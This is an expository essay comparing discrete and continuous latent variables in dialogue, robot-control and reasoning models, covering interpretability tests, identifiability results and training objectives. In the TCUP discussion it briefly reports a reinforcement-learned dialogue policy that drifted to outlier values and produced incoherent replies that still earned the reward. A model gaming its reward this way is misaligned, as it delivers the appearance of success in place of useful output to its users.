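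Language models now do most of this naming. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which one model writes a description from activating examples and another uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. A complementary test generates new text from the description and checks whether the feature activates. For a dialogue code, one could ask people to write replies that fit its name and see whether the inference network assigns them that code. This would catch names that are too broad. For example, "gives information" may fit all the replies in a code, but the network would assign most new replies written to fit that name to other codes.

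Chen (2026) shows in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that checking a name on new examples also needs a control. In one common test, a language model reads a feature's description and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In passages that activated the feature, the strongest activation was usually exactly in the middle. Chen reconstructed the marks for 500 features and applied a rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked. The rule ignored the description but scored 0.979 in balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

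The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed position in the few cases where position and correct answer disagreed. But we can't tell from their scores alone whether the descriptions mattered. Chen found better evidence on passages cut at random points. One model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the feature's activity when the model was given the correct description, and 0.013 when it was given a description of some other feature. A naming study of dialogue codes could include the same control by giving some workers the name of a different code.

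Codes with accurate names can still be duplicates, like the several LIDM codes that all corresponded to saying goodbye. Tests of one category at a time do not detect duplicates, so *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) introduces a test of whether people can tell topics apart. It also notes that human evaluation of topic models is still scarce.

### The same meaning in every context

In a third thought experiment, a code controls the reply and has a clear meaning within any one context, but not across contexts. When the user asks whether a restaurant is cheap, code 1 produces "yes" and code 2 produces "no". When the user asks whether it is nearby, code 1 produces "no" and code 2 produces "yes". Changing the code always reverses the answer. But if the two questions are equally common, each code produces "yes" half the time, and its homogeneity with respect to the two answers is zero. Someone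 who named code 1 "agree" after reading only price questions would be wrong about every question on location.

Ordinary training does not prevent this. Zhao and colleagues explain that in the usual conditional model, where the inference network and the decoder both receive the context, the objective encourages the code to carry information the context does not supply. The same code can therefore add different information in different contexts. LIDM's intent 0, which accompanied apologies in some turns and a farewell in another, looks like a milder version of the flipping code.

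To fix this, they withhold the context from the inference network and train that network separately, so that a given sentence receives the same code wherever it occurs. The codes therefore describe sentences consistently, but the decoder that writes the system's replies still receives the context and might respond to the same code differently in different contexts.

It is debatable how constant a code's meaning should be. A code for recommending a restaurant should lead to different restaurants in different conversations. The word "okay" is a harder case, because it can accept an offer or merely show that the speaker is listening. An inference network whose only input is the word has to give both uses the same code, which mixes two dialogue acts. Zhao and colleagues note that an utterance's meaning depends heavily on its context, and they built a second model that learns codes by predicting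 the neighbouring utterances. The premise should therefore be that the category a person would use to predict the system's behaviour stays constant, rather than that the same words always get the same code.

### Describing a reply and deciding on one

Most tests of interpretability use the inference network to assign codes to finished replies, usually written by people. These codes describe the replies and may not be the ones the system would have chosen.

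In the restaurant example from the first section, the policy network favoured code 1, but code 2 was by far the most probable once the reply was known. Code 2 best describes this reply, but it was not the system's decision, because the system did not write the reply and would more often have chosen code 1 on its own. A perfect homogeneity score for the inferred codes would show only that the inference network classifies human sentences well.

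An ordinary cluster label describes existing data. A clustering algorithm can sort last year's call-centre transcripts into complaints and enquiries, but the labels played no part in producing the calls. To turn such labels into decisions, a model needs a policy network that chooses a label before the reply is generated and a decoder that conditions the reply on that label.

The natural test is to compare the policy network's most probable code with the code inferred from the human reply. Zhao and colleagues report how often the two match, which ranged from about a third of the time in casual conversation to about four fifths for system turns in one set of task-oriented dialogues. Low accuracy is hard to interpret, though, because several replies may be equally appropriate. If people would choose among three codes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, even a perfect policy network can be right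 only half the time. A fairer test is whether the network assigns the right probabilities. Across all the contexts where it gives code 2 a probability of 0.3, about 30% of the human replies should have code 2. Zhao and colleagues also report perplexity, which reflects the probability that the policy network gave to the inferred codes. It can be read as an effective number of options, and they consider it more useful than accuracy for open-ended conversation.

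The policy network fails the test if knowing the context does not improve its predictions. Some models fail it by design. Fleuret's Transformer, for instance, draws its codes uniformly whatever the context. Such a code is drawn before the text is generated and can determine much of it, but it is closer to a random choice than to a response to the context.

A good match with human replies is only indirect evidence about the system's own decisions. Direct evidence requires letting the policy network choose the code and the decoder write the reply, then asking people whether the code's name fits the reply.

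### Agreement between training runs

A random seed, unrelated to LIDM's seed labels, determines the model's initial parameters and usually the order of the training data. Changing it gives a new run of the same method. Code numbers are arbitrary, so code 7 in one run may correspond to code 31 in another, and comparing runs means comparing how they group the utterances.

V-measure can also be used here. According to scikit-learn's documentation page for *sklearn.metrics.v_measure_score*, swapping the two labellings does not change the score, so it can measure agreement when the correct labels are unknown. Another option is the Rand index, the share of all pairs of utterances that both runs group together or both runs separate.

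Suppose a corpus contains two requests and two offers about restaurants, and two of each about hotels. One run separates requests from offers, and the other separates restaurants from hotels. Knowing an utterance's code in one run gives no information about its code in the other, so the V-measure is 0. The Rand index is 0.43, because the runs happen to agree on 12 of the 28 pairs. Rosenberg and Hirschberg discuss this weakness of pair-counting measures and the corrections for it, which have their own problems.

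Both runs in this example have codes that anyone could name, and either model might use its codes to control its replies. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't prevent us from interpreting a single trained system or overriding its choices. But it is an objection to the stronger claim that training has discovered the intentions in the data, since training on the same data produced two different sets of codes.

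Researchers in the related field of topic models have often neglected variation between runs. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues reviewed forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed better coherence, and found that only eleven reported several runs or significance tests. Agreement between runs of LIDM would also be hard to interpret, because its seed labels give the same replies the same codes in every run and so would produce some of the agreement.

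Hand-written dialogue acts do not have this difficulty because their designers define them. Retraining may change how often the system makes a request or how well it words one, but the definition of "request" stays the same.

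## Discrete and continuous latent variables compared

The premises behind the word "intention" don't require a discrete variable. A continuous variable could control the output and keep the same meaning in every context, and a discrete variable could fail to do either. The contrast that Wen and colleagues drew in 2017 therefore reduces to the narrower question of what one gains by restricting z to a finite set of values while keeping the rest of the model the same.

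### Short lists and long ones

One advantage of a discrete latent variable is that a person can list its values. With LIDM's 50 codes, someone could generate ten replies from each code and note what those replies have in common, all in a day. The values of a continuous variable can't be listed this way, so the person has to choose which points to look at.

Many later models, however, have far too many codes to list. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) introduced LaRL (latent action reinforcement learning), a dialogue system that chooses each reply with ten variables of twenty values each. That makes 20¹⁰ codes, or about 10 trillion. The larger of its two datasets has 8,438 training dialogues, so the system can have used only a tiny fraction of its codes in training.

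The ten variables have only 200 values in total, and one could try to name those instead. This works if each variable controls one aspect of the reply, for example if the third always determines which part of town the reply mentions, but LaRL's training does not require that. In one version, the decoder starts from the sum of ten learned vectors, one for each chosen value. In another, it also reweights the ten vectors for every word. In both versions, the effect of one value may depend on the other nine.

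### Several peaks at once

A discrete variable can also keep alternatives separate. After "I want a cheap restaurant", a system might reasonably ask about the area or recommend a place. A categorical policy can give each option a probability of 0.5 and put no probability between them. A Gaussian policy has a single peak, so if it has to cover two separate regions, it may put most of its probability on the empty space between them. The decoder can compensate by treating every point on one side of a boundary as a question and every point on the other side as a recommendation.

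In *Piecewise Latent Variables for Neural Variational Text Processing*, Serban, Ororbia and colleagues (2016) tried to remove this work from the decoder while keeping the latent variables continuous. They divided the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces and had the network set the density on each piece. With three pieces of relative densities 4, 1 and 4, the outer pieces each have probability 4/9 and the middle one has 1/9, so the distribution has two peaks. A vector of d such variables can have 2^d peaks. The dialogue version used 100 variables per reply, which allows far more peaks than LaRL has codes.

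They tested the variables on technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. One score measured how well the actions in a generated reply, such as "install", matched those in the human reply. Another did the same for technical objects, such as "Firefox".

| Latent variables | Actions (F1) | Objects (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | 2.43 |
| Gaussian | 9.24 | 2.49 |
| Piecewise | 5.00 | 2.49 |
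| Both kinds | 8.41 | 3.72 |

The extra peaks barely helped on their own. Combined with Gaussian variables, they improved the match on objects, which Serban and colleagues attributed to objects being rare and mutually exclusive. But the test may have been unfair to the piecewise variables, because the models set every latent variable to its median before generating a reply. For the heights 4, 1 and 4, the median is in the middle of the least probable piece.

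So a continuous variable's distribution can have several peaks. But anyone interpreting a piecewise variable would probably start by numbering its pieces, and the piece number is a discrete code. The position within the piece remains continuous.

### What the data can determine

Training can discover categories in the data only if those categories fit the data better than others do. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its parameters, usually apart from some harmless changes. The simplest such change is relabelling. Code numbers are arbitrary, so swapping two of them doesn't change the probability of any reply.

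Splitting a category does not change the distribution of the data. Suppose one code stands for farewells and has a probability of 0.6 in some context. Replacing it with two codes that have probabilities of 0.3 each and produce the same farewells gives exactly the same distribution of replies. Merging categories can also leave the distribution unchanged, because a strong decoder can produce both apologies and farewells from one code in the right proportions. Posterior collapse occurs when all the codes merge in this way.

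The data may not even determine which utterances belong together. In the earlier example of eight utterances, one run separated requests from offers and the other separated restaurants from hotels. In both models, each code has probability 1/2 and produces each of its four utterances with probability 1/4, so every utterance has probability 1/8. The two models therefore fit the data equally well, and with exact inference their ELBOs are equal. Using a discrete variable does not determine which categories training will find.

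Continuous variables have a similar problem, which Locatello and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned into a theorem. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates corresponds to one underlying factor. Suppose z₁ controls how polite a reply is and z₂ how long it is, and both are independent standard Gaussians. Now define

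u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first recovers z₁ and z₂ from them produces the same replies with the same probabilities, so no amount of text can show which pair of coordinates is right. With this decoder, however, changing u₁ alone changes both politeness and length.

The theorem assumes at least two latent dimensions and a prior whose density factorises, p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d). Under these assumptions, infinitely many alternative models have the same distribution of data but completely mix the coordinates of z. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's thesis, explains that changing any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of the alternative. A method that receives only the data can't distinguish the original model from such an alternative, so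 any representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

This impossibility result concerns arbitrary models, so disentanglement may still succeed in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for the structure of real data, which may lead some models to converge on the disentangled solution. A longer version of the original paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the proof covers only factorised priors, though similar results probably hold for others. The theorem does not apply to categorical variables, because they have no density, and it does not prove that discrete variables are easier to interpret.

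Kivva and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, prove that under different assumptions the data determine both the latent space and the decoder, without labels or other side information. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussians, so the latent points form several clusters, which may overlap. Their decoder has to be piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of flat pieces joined together, like a network with ReLU activations. It also has to be roughly one-to-one, so that different latent points give different outputs.

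Even so, the data alone can't fully determine the latent space. A rotation, stretch or shift turns one mixture of Gaussians into another, and a piecewise affine decoder can undo it, so the coordinates may be as mixed as u₁ and u₂ above. But a reversible transformation of this kind cannot merge two clusters or split one. The result is a set of clusters with arbitrary numbering, which is close to what people want from a discrete code, although the space is continuous. The theorem doesn't cover LIDM or LaRL, because their recurrent decoders use curved functions and so are not piecewise affine.

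Both results support building assumptions into the model or supplying some supervision. Assumptions alone can make continuous variables fairly readable. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (Felhi, 2023) represents a sentence by several continuous vectors and connects them to the words through a Transformer's attention mechanism. Earlier research had found that attention often follows grammatical structure without being trained to. In Felhi's first model, different vectors came to represent different syntactic roles, such as subject or object, although the training data had no grammatical labels.

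Felhi also intervened on the vectors. Redrawing one at random changes the words that fill one role, and swapping one between two sentences transfers the corresponding part. A second model separates syntax from meaning, and can turn an active sentence into a passive one by changing only the syntax variables. It transferred syntax and meaning between sentences as well as an earlier supervised model that used 50,000 annotated examples.

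This is good evidence that continuous variables can be readable to some extent. However, a person can read only which vector governs which role. They cannot tell from the numbers in the object's vector that the object is a guitar, and have to run the decoder to find out. The models also encode existing sentences rather than choose what to say in a conversation, so their variables describe sentences and are not decisions.

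### Categorical and Gaussian actions in dialogue

Zhao and colleagues compared discrete and continuous latent variables directly in LaRL. LaRL's decoder receives only z, whereas LIDM's also receives the context. The same code therefore produces the same distribution of replies in every conversation, which rules out the behaviour of LIDM's intent 0. However, z must then carry everything the reply needs from the context, which is one reason LaRL has so many codes.

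They trained a categorical version with ten 20-way variables and a Gaussian version with 200 dimensions. Training with the usual ELBO worked badly for both because the decoder learned from values supplied by the inference network but in use received quite different values from the policy network. The Gaussian version's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts human replies, rose to about 110,000. A simpler objective, which they call the lite ELBO, trains the decoder on values drawn from the policy network and adds a small penalty, with weight β, for deviating from a fixed prior. With this objective both versions reached a perplexity of 5.35, so the objective mattered far more here than the type of variable.

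One task was to negotiate with a simulated partner over objects such as hats and balls. After supervised training, the Gaussian version earned a higher average reward than the categorical version (4.48 against 2.67). After reinforcement learning, the categorical version did better, with a best reward of 7.27 against 6.67. Zhao and colleagues conclude that categorical variables make better action spaces, and add that reinforcement learning on the Gaussian version was unstable and often diverged.

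They suspect the reason is exploration. A Gaussian space is unbounded, so reinforcement learning can push the policy into regions that the decoder never encountered in training, where its output is unpredictable. A categorical policy can only pick from a fixed set of values. This explanation is plausible, but with 10 trillion codes the policy will also reach many combinations that the decoder has not seen, even though the individual values are familiar. Without the penalty (β = 0), the Gaussian version scored higher, by 4.83 to 4.23. Both scores were low because the policies had become so nearly deterministic that they hardly explored. The advantage of categorical variables thus depended on how the model was regularised.

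Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2020) suggested in *LAVA* that z in LaRL might represent the state of the conversation more than the system's next action, because LaRL computes z from the context and never from the reply. To tie z to actions, they added an auto-encoding task, in which a network compresses a reply into z and the decoder reconstructs the reply from it. They tried pre-training the decoder on this task, alternating between this task and generating replies from context, and penalising the policy for departing from the code that the auto-encoder assigned to the human reply.

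For categorical variables, the penalty worked best, raising the success rate after reinforcement learning on the MultiWOZ dialogues from 78.2% to 83.4%. For Gaussian variables, it slightly lowered the rate, and alternating between tasks worked best, with 70.4%. This is the clearest advantage for categorical variables in dialogue. It does not establish whether they are interpretable, and Lubis and colleagues call the lack of interpretability and controllability a major challenge for this family of models.

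LAVA's analysis also relies on distances between codes, which a categorical variable does not have. To show that similar actions lie close together, the researchers picked two replies and generated others from points on the path between them. With LAVA, most of the intermediate replies concerned bookings, while those from their copy of LaRL included unrelated actions such as giving an address. The path runs through the continuous vectors that represent the codes inside the network, so some of the evidence that these discrete codes are meaningful comes from a continuous space.

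Two years later, Vlastelica, Ernst and Szarvas (2022) reported the opposite ranking in *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies*. They argue that Gaussian variables had done badly partly because earlier systems estimated each gradient from a single dialogue, which made it noisy. Their system, TCUP, estimates each gradient from several dialogues, reuses replies that have already succeeded, and lowers the reward when the policy moves away from the standard Gaussian. It also trains the decoder on values from both the inference network and the policy network. The Gaussian version of TCUP had a success rate of 95.9%, compared with 92.1% for the categorical version and 93.5% for LAVA.

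| Comparison after reinforcement learning | Categorical | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| LaRL, negotiation reward, β = 0.01 | 7.27 | 6.67 |
| LaRL, negotiation reward, β = 0 | 4.23 | 4.83 |
| LAVA, best success rate | 83.4% | 70.4% |
| TCUP, success rate | 92.1% | 95.9% |
| TCUP, BLEU | 14.3 | 10.3 |

Only comparisons within a row are fair. A change in the official scoring script raised LAVA's best result from 83.4% to 94.8%, a larger difference than the one between TCUP's two versions.

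TCUP also supports part of LaRL's explanation. Without the added regularisation, the Gaussian policy learned to pick outliers, and its replies became incoherent while still earning the reward. But penalising outliers also slowed this deterioration, so a discrete variable was not the only remedy. The Gaussian version had a higher success score than the categorical one but a lower BLEU score, and Vlastelica and colleagues found that the trade-off between the two measures depended on the strength of the regularisation. A categorical version tuned to accept the same loss of BLEU might have matched the Gaussian version's success.

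The Caliński–Harabasz index measures how well a latent space separates human categories by comparing the spread between groups with the spread within them. A higher score means tighter and more distinct groups. With replies grouped by domain, such as hotels or trains, TCUP's Gaussian space scored 345 after supervised training, while the categorical versions of LAVA and LaRL had scored 105 and 93. With replies grouped by type of action, the scores were 81 for TCUP, 25 for LAVA and 23 for LaRL.

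Vlastelica and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because their space is continuous and unbounded and the others are categorical. The LAVA paper contains a somewhat better comparison. Its Gaussian versions of LAVA and LaRL scored 107 and 48 by domain, also well below TCUP. If the labels and data are close enough to compare, most of TCUP's advantage comes from its training rather than its continuous space. Domain is also an easy category to separate, since words like "hotel" identify it, and separating hotels from trains does not show what the system has decided to do about either.

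### A closer comparison in robot control

The categorical and Gaussian versions in the dialogue experiments differ in size, in how the decoder uses z and in how training obtains gradients. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) comes closer to changing only the type of latent variable. Its system controls a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. A text encoder turns an instruction into six codes, each from a shared list of 32. A planner combines these codes with camera images to choose a series of motion codes, and a third network turns those into motor commands. Only the text encoder receives the words, so two instructions with the same codes have the same effect on the robot.

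The researchers also trained a continuous planner with the same data and procedure. It received the text encoder's six vectors directly, without the step that replaces each one with the nearest codebook entry. On 200 paraphrased instructions, the discrete planner succeeded 77% of the time and the continuous planner 65.5%. On 100 episodes with standard instructions, the discrete planner succeeded 93% of the time and the continuous planner 82%.

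Arora and colleagues suggest that rounding removes small errors. Suppose two codebook entries lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and an unusual paraphrase produces 0.2 where the standard instruction gives 0. The discrete planner still receives 0, while the continuous planner receives 0.2, a value that may not have appeared in training. But if the paraphrase produces 0.6, rounding increases the error from 0.6 to 1.

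Both effects appear in the full test of 4,092 paraphrases. When a paraphrase received the same codes as the standard instruction, the robot succeeded 91.0% of the time, about as often as with standard wording. In 181 episodes, the paraphrase received the codes of a different task. All of these episodes failed, and in 175 the robot carried out the wrong task.

The differences between the planners are statistically significant across episodes, but the researchers trained each planner with only one random seed, so another run could give a smaller gap. The continuous planner also used vectors from an encoder built for rounding, and it might have performed better with an encoder designed to produce continuous vectors. The result, which concerns reliability more than readability, shows that rounding helped this system.

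The codes did make errors easier to diagnose. The standard instruction to put the bowl on top of the cabinet has the codes 16, 16, 16, 27, 16, 16. The fourth position represents the object and the other five represent the goal. In 32 of the 34 paraphrases that said "sideboard" instead of "cabinet", the 16s changed to 13s, the code for putting the bowl on the plate. Anyone checking the codes could have spotted the mistake before the arm moved.

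Continuous vectors could be matched to the nearest known task in a similar way, but this would require choosing a distance threshold, whereas codes either match exactly or do not. Both methods rely on a short list of known tasks, in this case ten. Another 417 paraphrases received codes that belonged to none of the ten tasks, and the robot still succeeded in about a third of those episodes. In these cases, one can tell from the codes that something is unusual, but not what the robot will do.

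The motion codes come closer to the original hope for discrete variables. The 32 coarse codes were learned without labels and are few enough for a person to inspect them all. Code 27 closes the gripper in 91% of the movements it covers, and codes 10 and 30 always open it. A plan to pick something up reads as a series of steps, such as approach, descend, grasp and lift. The codes are readable because there are few of them and the set of movements is simple. Discreteness alone does not explain this, since LaRL's variables are just as discrete but harder to read.

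### Reading a continuous state afterwards

If the main goal is a short list of values, one could train a continuous model and cluster its internal states afterward. The Cambridge group's projection of NDM's action vectors showed clear groups, which suggests that this can work. But a continuous space need not contain clusters. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) looked for them in V-JEPA 2, which learns from video by predicting the internal representation of hidden parts of a clip. Liu left the model unchanged and trained a small quantizer to assign one of eight codes to each patch of a video, then used the most common code among the patches to represent the whole clip.

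Only five of the eight codes were used. Liu compared pairs of activities, such as archery and bowling, and found that their code distributions differed by more than chance would explain, but the differences were small. Nearly all the archery clips and about 90% of the bowling clips received code 5, and the rest of the bowling clips received code 4. If the two activities are equally common, a clip with code 5 has only a 53% chance of being archery.

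Across the three pairs, the codes carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the activity. Liu reports this as 1.2% to 3.9% of the three bits that eight codes could hold. Three bits is too strict a standard, because telling two activities apart takes at most one bit, but the figures are low even compared with one bit. Liu concludes that the model represents activities as gradual variations on a shared core, without sharp boundaries.

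The choice of quantizer also affected the outcome. When Liu averaged the patches of each frame before assigning codes, archery and bowling no longer differed significantly, and under other training settings most of the codes fell out of use. Weak codes may therefore result from the quantization method as well as the model. Even good codes could only describe V-JEPA 2's states and would not be decision variables, because the model does not use them.

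Another option is to train a network to translate a continuous state into words, without codes. Liu objects that such a translator can use what it has learned about language to produce a fluent, plausible description even when the state contains little of what is described. It is hard to tell whether a given detail came from the state or from the translator.

The same objection applies when the translator reads discrete codes. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose Discrete Latent Reasoning, in which a language model reasons in codes before it answers. To create the codes, they render written solutions as images, compress the images into a few vectors and match each vector to the nearest of 10,000 codebook entries. The model then learns to produce these codes the same way it produces words.

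The method makes reasoning much shorter. On grade-school mathematics problems, a version built on the model Qwen3-VL-4B used between six and seven codes, compared with 127 tokens for written reasoning. It solved 63.3% of the problems, while written reasoning solved 81.2% and the closest continuous method, which also starts from images of written solutions, solved 37.8%. The discrete method scored 48.0% before reinforcement learning, so the extra training explains much, but not all, of its lead over the continuous method. The discrete and continuous methods tied at 72.7% on SVAMP, another set of problems.

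A separate decoder translates each series of codes into text, so nobody has to name the 10,000 codes. In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The translation contains the right calculation, 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but gives the distances in miles. In another, Eliza earns overtime, but the translation attributes her wages to "Ethan" and mentions "extra comic pays".

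The decoder learned to write complete solutions, so it invents a name when the codes don't specify one. Chang and colleagues regard these errors as trivial because the arithmetic and final answer are right, which is fair if the only question is whether the codes contain the calculation. But a reader who has only the translation can't tell an invented name from a real one, and can't be sure that the decoder never invents a step of the calculation in the same way.

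This kind of reading doesn't depend on discreteness either. Early in codebook training, the same decoder also learned to reconstruct solutions from the unrounded continuous vectors. Discrete codes make one check easier, because a researcher can replace a single code with another to which the model assigns a high probability and leave the rest of the series unchanged. If the translation changes from 180 to 240 and the model's answer changes to match, the translation probably reflects something the model uses. If only the translation changes, the calculation it describes may not be the one that produced the answer.

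## Dialogue codes learned without labels

LIDM's codes got their first meanings from clustering, and the only evidence for calling them intentions was three printed dialogues. Two later studies learned codes from conversations without any labels for what a reply does, and measured how readable the codes were. Zhao and colleagues (2018) used sentences and short dialogues, while Hudeček and Dušek (2022) used a system that also had to query a database and complete the user's task. Without seed labels to anchor the codes, both models were fully exposed to posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores the latent variable.

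### Why the ELBO discourages informative codes

Zhao and colleagues trace the collapse to the ELBO itself. Their first model is an autoencoder for single sentences, with no dialogue context. An inference network turns a sentence x into a distribution over codes, q(z | x), and a decoder reconstructs the sentence from a sampled code. The prior p(z) gives every code the same probability. Averaged over all the sentences in the data, the second term of the ELBO is

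E_x[ KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) ] = E_x Σ_z q(z | x) · log [ q(z | x) / p(z) ]

Let q(z) be the average of q(z | x) over the sentences, that is, how often the inference network uses each code overall. Multiplying and dividing the fraction by q(z) splits the logarithm in two:

log [ q(z | x) / p(z) ] = log [ q(z | x) / q(z) ] + log [ q(z) / p(z) ]

The average of the first part is the mutual information between code and sentence. The second part doesn't depend on the sentence, and its average is the divergence of the overall code use from the prior. Therefore

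E_x[ KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) ] = I(Z, X) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The ELBO subtracts this whole sum, so it penalises every bit of information that the code carries about the sentence.

Suppose the data consist of four equally common sentences and there are four codes. The table gives the values in bits for four ways of assigning codes, each with the best possible decoder.

| Assignment of codes | Reconstruction | I(Z, X) | KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) | ELBO | ELBO + I(Z, X) |
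|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different code for each sentence | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| One code for two sentences, another for the other two | −1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| The same code for all four | −2 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| A random code each time | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Perfectly informative codes and random codes have the same ELBO. In the first row, the decoder reconstructs every sentence without error, but the 2-bit penalty cancels the gain. In the last row, the decoder ignores the code and gives each sentence a probability of 1/4, which models the data equally well. The ELBO therefore does not favor informative codes if the decoder can model the data without them. Ignoring the codes is also easier early in training, when they are still unreliable.

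Older remedies leave the objective mostly intact. One is to weaken the decoder so that it needs the code. Another, KL annealing, starts with a small weight on the penalty and gradually raises it. A third, the bag-of-words loss, makes the model predict which words the sentence contains from the code, without using the preceding words.

### Removing the penalty

Zhao and colleagues instead add I(Z, X) to the ELBO, which cancels the penalty on information and leaves

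E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The last column of the table gives its values. Using a different code for each sentence is now clearly the best solution, and using one code for everything is still the worst. The model has to use all the codes about equally often, but each code can carry as much information as is useful for decoding. However, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the likelihood. The first row scores 0, which is above the true log probability of −2 bits for each sentence.

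The remaining term is easier to compute for a discrete variable. It requires q(z), an average over the whole dataset. For continuous variables, earlier researchers had to approximate the divergence between q(z) and the prior with adversarial training or a similar method. For a categorical variable, one can average the code probabilities over a small batch of sentences and compute the divergence directly. With a batch of one sentence, the objective reduces to the ordinary ELBO. The results improved as the batch grew and levelled off at about thirty sentences.

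They tested the objective on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text, using twenty ten-way variables.

| Model | Perplexity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without codes | 116.2 | – |
| Autoencoder with no KL term | 66.5 | 0.349 |
| ELBO with annealing and bag-of-words loss | 70.8 | 0.286 |
| Objective of Zhao and colleagues | 52.5 | 1.18 |

With the ELBO alone, the mutual information was zero. The perplexities in the last three rows measure reconstruction, since the decoder receives a code computed from the sentence it has to predict. These models' advantage over the language model therefore shows that the codes carry information, not that the models would predict new text better.

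The autoencoder with no KL term also had no penalty on information, yet its mutual information was less than a third of that achieved with the new objective. Zhao and colleagues found that it quickly learned to reconstruct its training sentences but overfitted. Cancelling the penalty therefore explains only part of the new objective's higher mutual information, and the requirement to spread sentences over all the codes probably accounts for much of the rest.

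A second model learns codes from context. Its inference network encodes an utterance, and two decoders predict the utterances before and after it. On Daily Dialog, a corpus of everyday conversations, its mutual information was 1.03, compared with 0.08 for the ELBO version. Here the version with no KL term reached 1.36, but its predictions were no better.

### Human categories and human names

To interpret the codes, Zhao and colleagues trained smaller models with three variables of five values each, which allow at most 125 codes. They compared the codes with human labels using homogeneity, a score that equals 1 if each code contains members of only one class.

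| Human labels | Reconstruction codes | Context codes |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 42 dialogue acts | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Switchboard, topic | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Daily Dialog, 5 dialogue acts | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Daily Dialog, emotion | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Switchboard consists of transcribed telephone conversations. A score of 0.48 means that knowing the code removes almost half the uncertainty about the dialogue act, which is substantial for a model trained without labels. The codes carry little information about topic or emotion.

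Neither way of learning codes was consistently better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Switchboard's 42 fine-grained acts depend on the exact words, which reconstruction codes preserve, while the neighbouring utterances are more informative about Daily Dialog's five broad acts. The dialogue acts in a corpus therefore depend partly on how finely the annotators divided them, and codes learned from different training signals divide the utterances differently.

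In the naming study, experts named the codes and crowd workers checked those names on new utterances. The study used conversations between a driver and an in-car assistant about navigation, weather and appointments.

| Measure | Reconstruction codes | Context codes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| Utterances that matched the name | 71.3% | 74.9% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.52 | 0.48 |

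This is much better evidence than LIDM's sample dialogues because the names came from some utterances and mostly fit others, which anyone relying on the names would need. But more than a quarter of the utterances did not match the names, and the workers agreed with one another only moderately, as measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Some of the names are also very broad. The experts called one code "requests", and its sample utterances are questions about rain and the nearest coffee shop. In the other model, a code with the same name includes "how about other coffee?" and "11 am please". Almost anything a driver wants from the assistant would fit this name. Workers also saw negative examples, but the table of results doesn't include the rate at which they accepted them. A match rate of 75% means much less if the name also fits most utterances from other codes.

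The models whose codes people read were also far smaller than the one with the best perplexity. That model's twenty ten-way variables allow 10²⁰ codes, and nobody tried to name them. The form of the code also matters when the number of codes stays near 1,000. A single 1,000-way variable is the simplest code to look up, since each number has one meaning, but it was the worst at encoding sentences, with a mutual information of 0.335 and a perplexity of 75.6. Five four-way variables had a mutual information of 0.809 and a perplexity of 68.4.

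Ideally, when a model has several variables, each controls something a person could name. It is hard to say what any single variable stands for in an example from Zhao and colleagues, who turn one sentence into another by switching its variables one at a time. The first sentence is about keeping a record of the checks you write, the next is about getting "all kinds of information and credit cards", and the one after that is about keeping track of credit cards. Each step changes several words at once.

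### From describing sentences to choosing replies

So far the codes only describe existing sentences. To use them to choose what to say next, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy network to predict the code of the next utterance from the conversation, and a new decoder to write the utterance from the conversation and the code. Because the decoder also receives the conversation, it could generate a reply without using the code. To discourage this, they passed the generated reply back through the inference network and added a loss that penalised the decoder if that network didn't recover the intended code.

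Attribute accuracy is the paper's term for the rate of recovery. Without the additional loss, attribute accuracy for reconstruction codes was 93.5% on the in-car dialogues and 84.7% on Switchboard. With the loss, it was 94.8% and 94.6%. Accuracy was much lower for context codes on Switchboard, where the loss raised it from 57.3% to 61.3%.

Attribute accuracy is measured with the same network that defined the codes. With the additional loss, the decoder was also trained to produce replies to which that network assigns the intended code. Suppose the network assigned the code "scheduling" to nearly every sentence beginning with "okay". The reply "okay, it will rain tomorrow" would then count as correct for that code, although no person would call it scheduling. People did judge the codes in the naming study, but they saw utterances from the corpus, not generated replies. A combined test would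 ask people whether the generated replies fit the experts' names for the codes.

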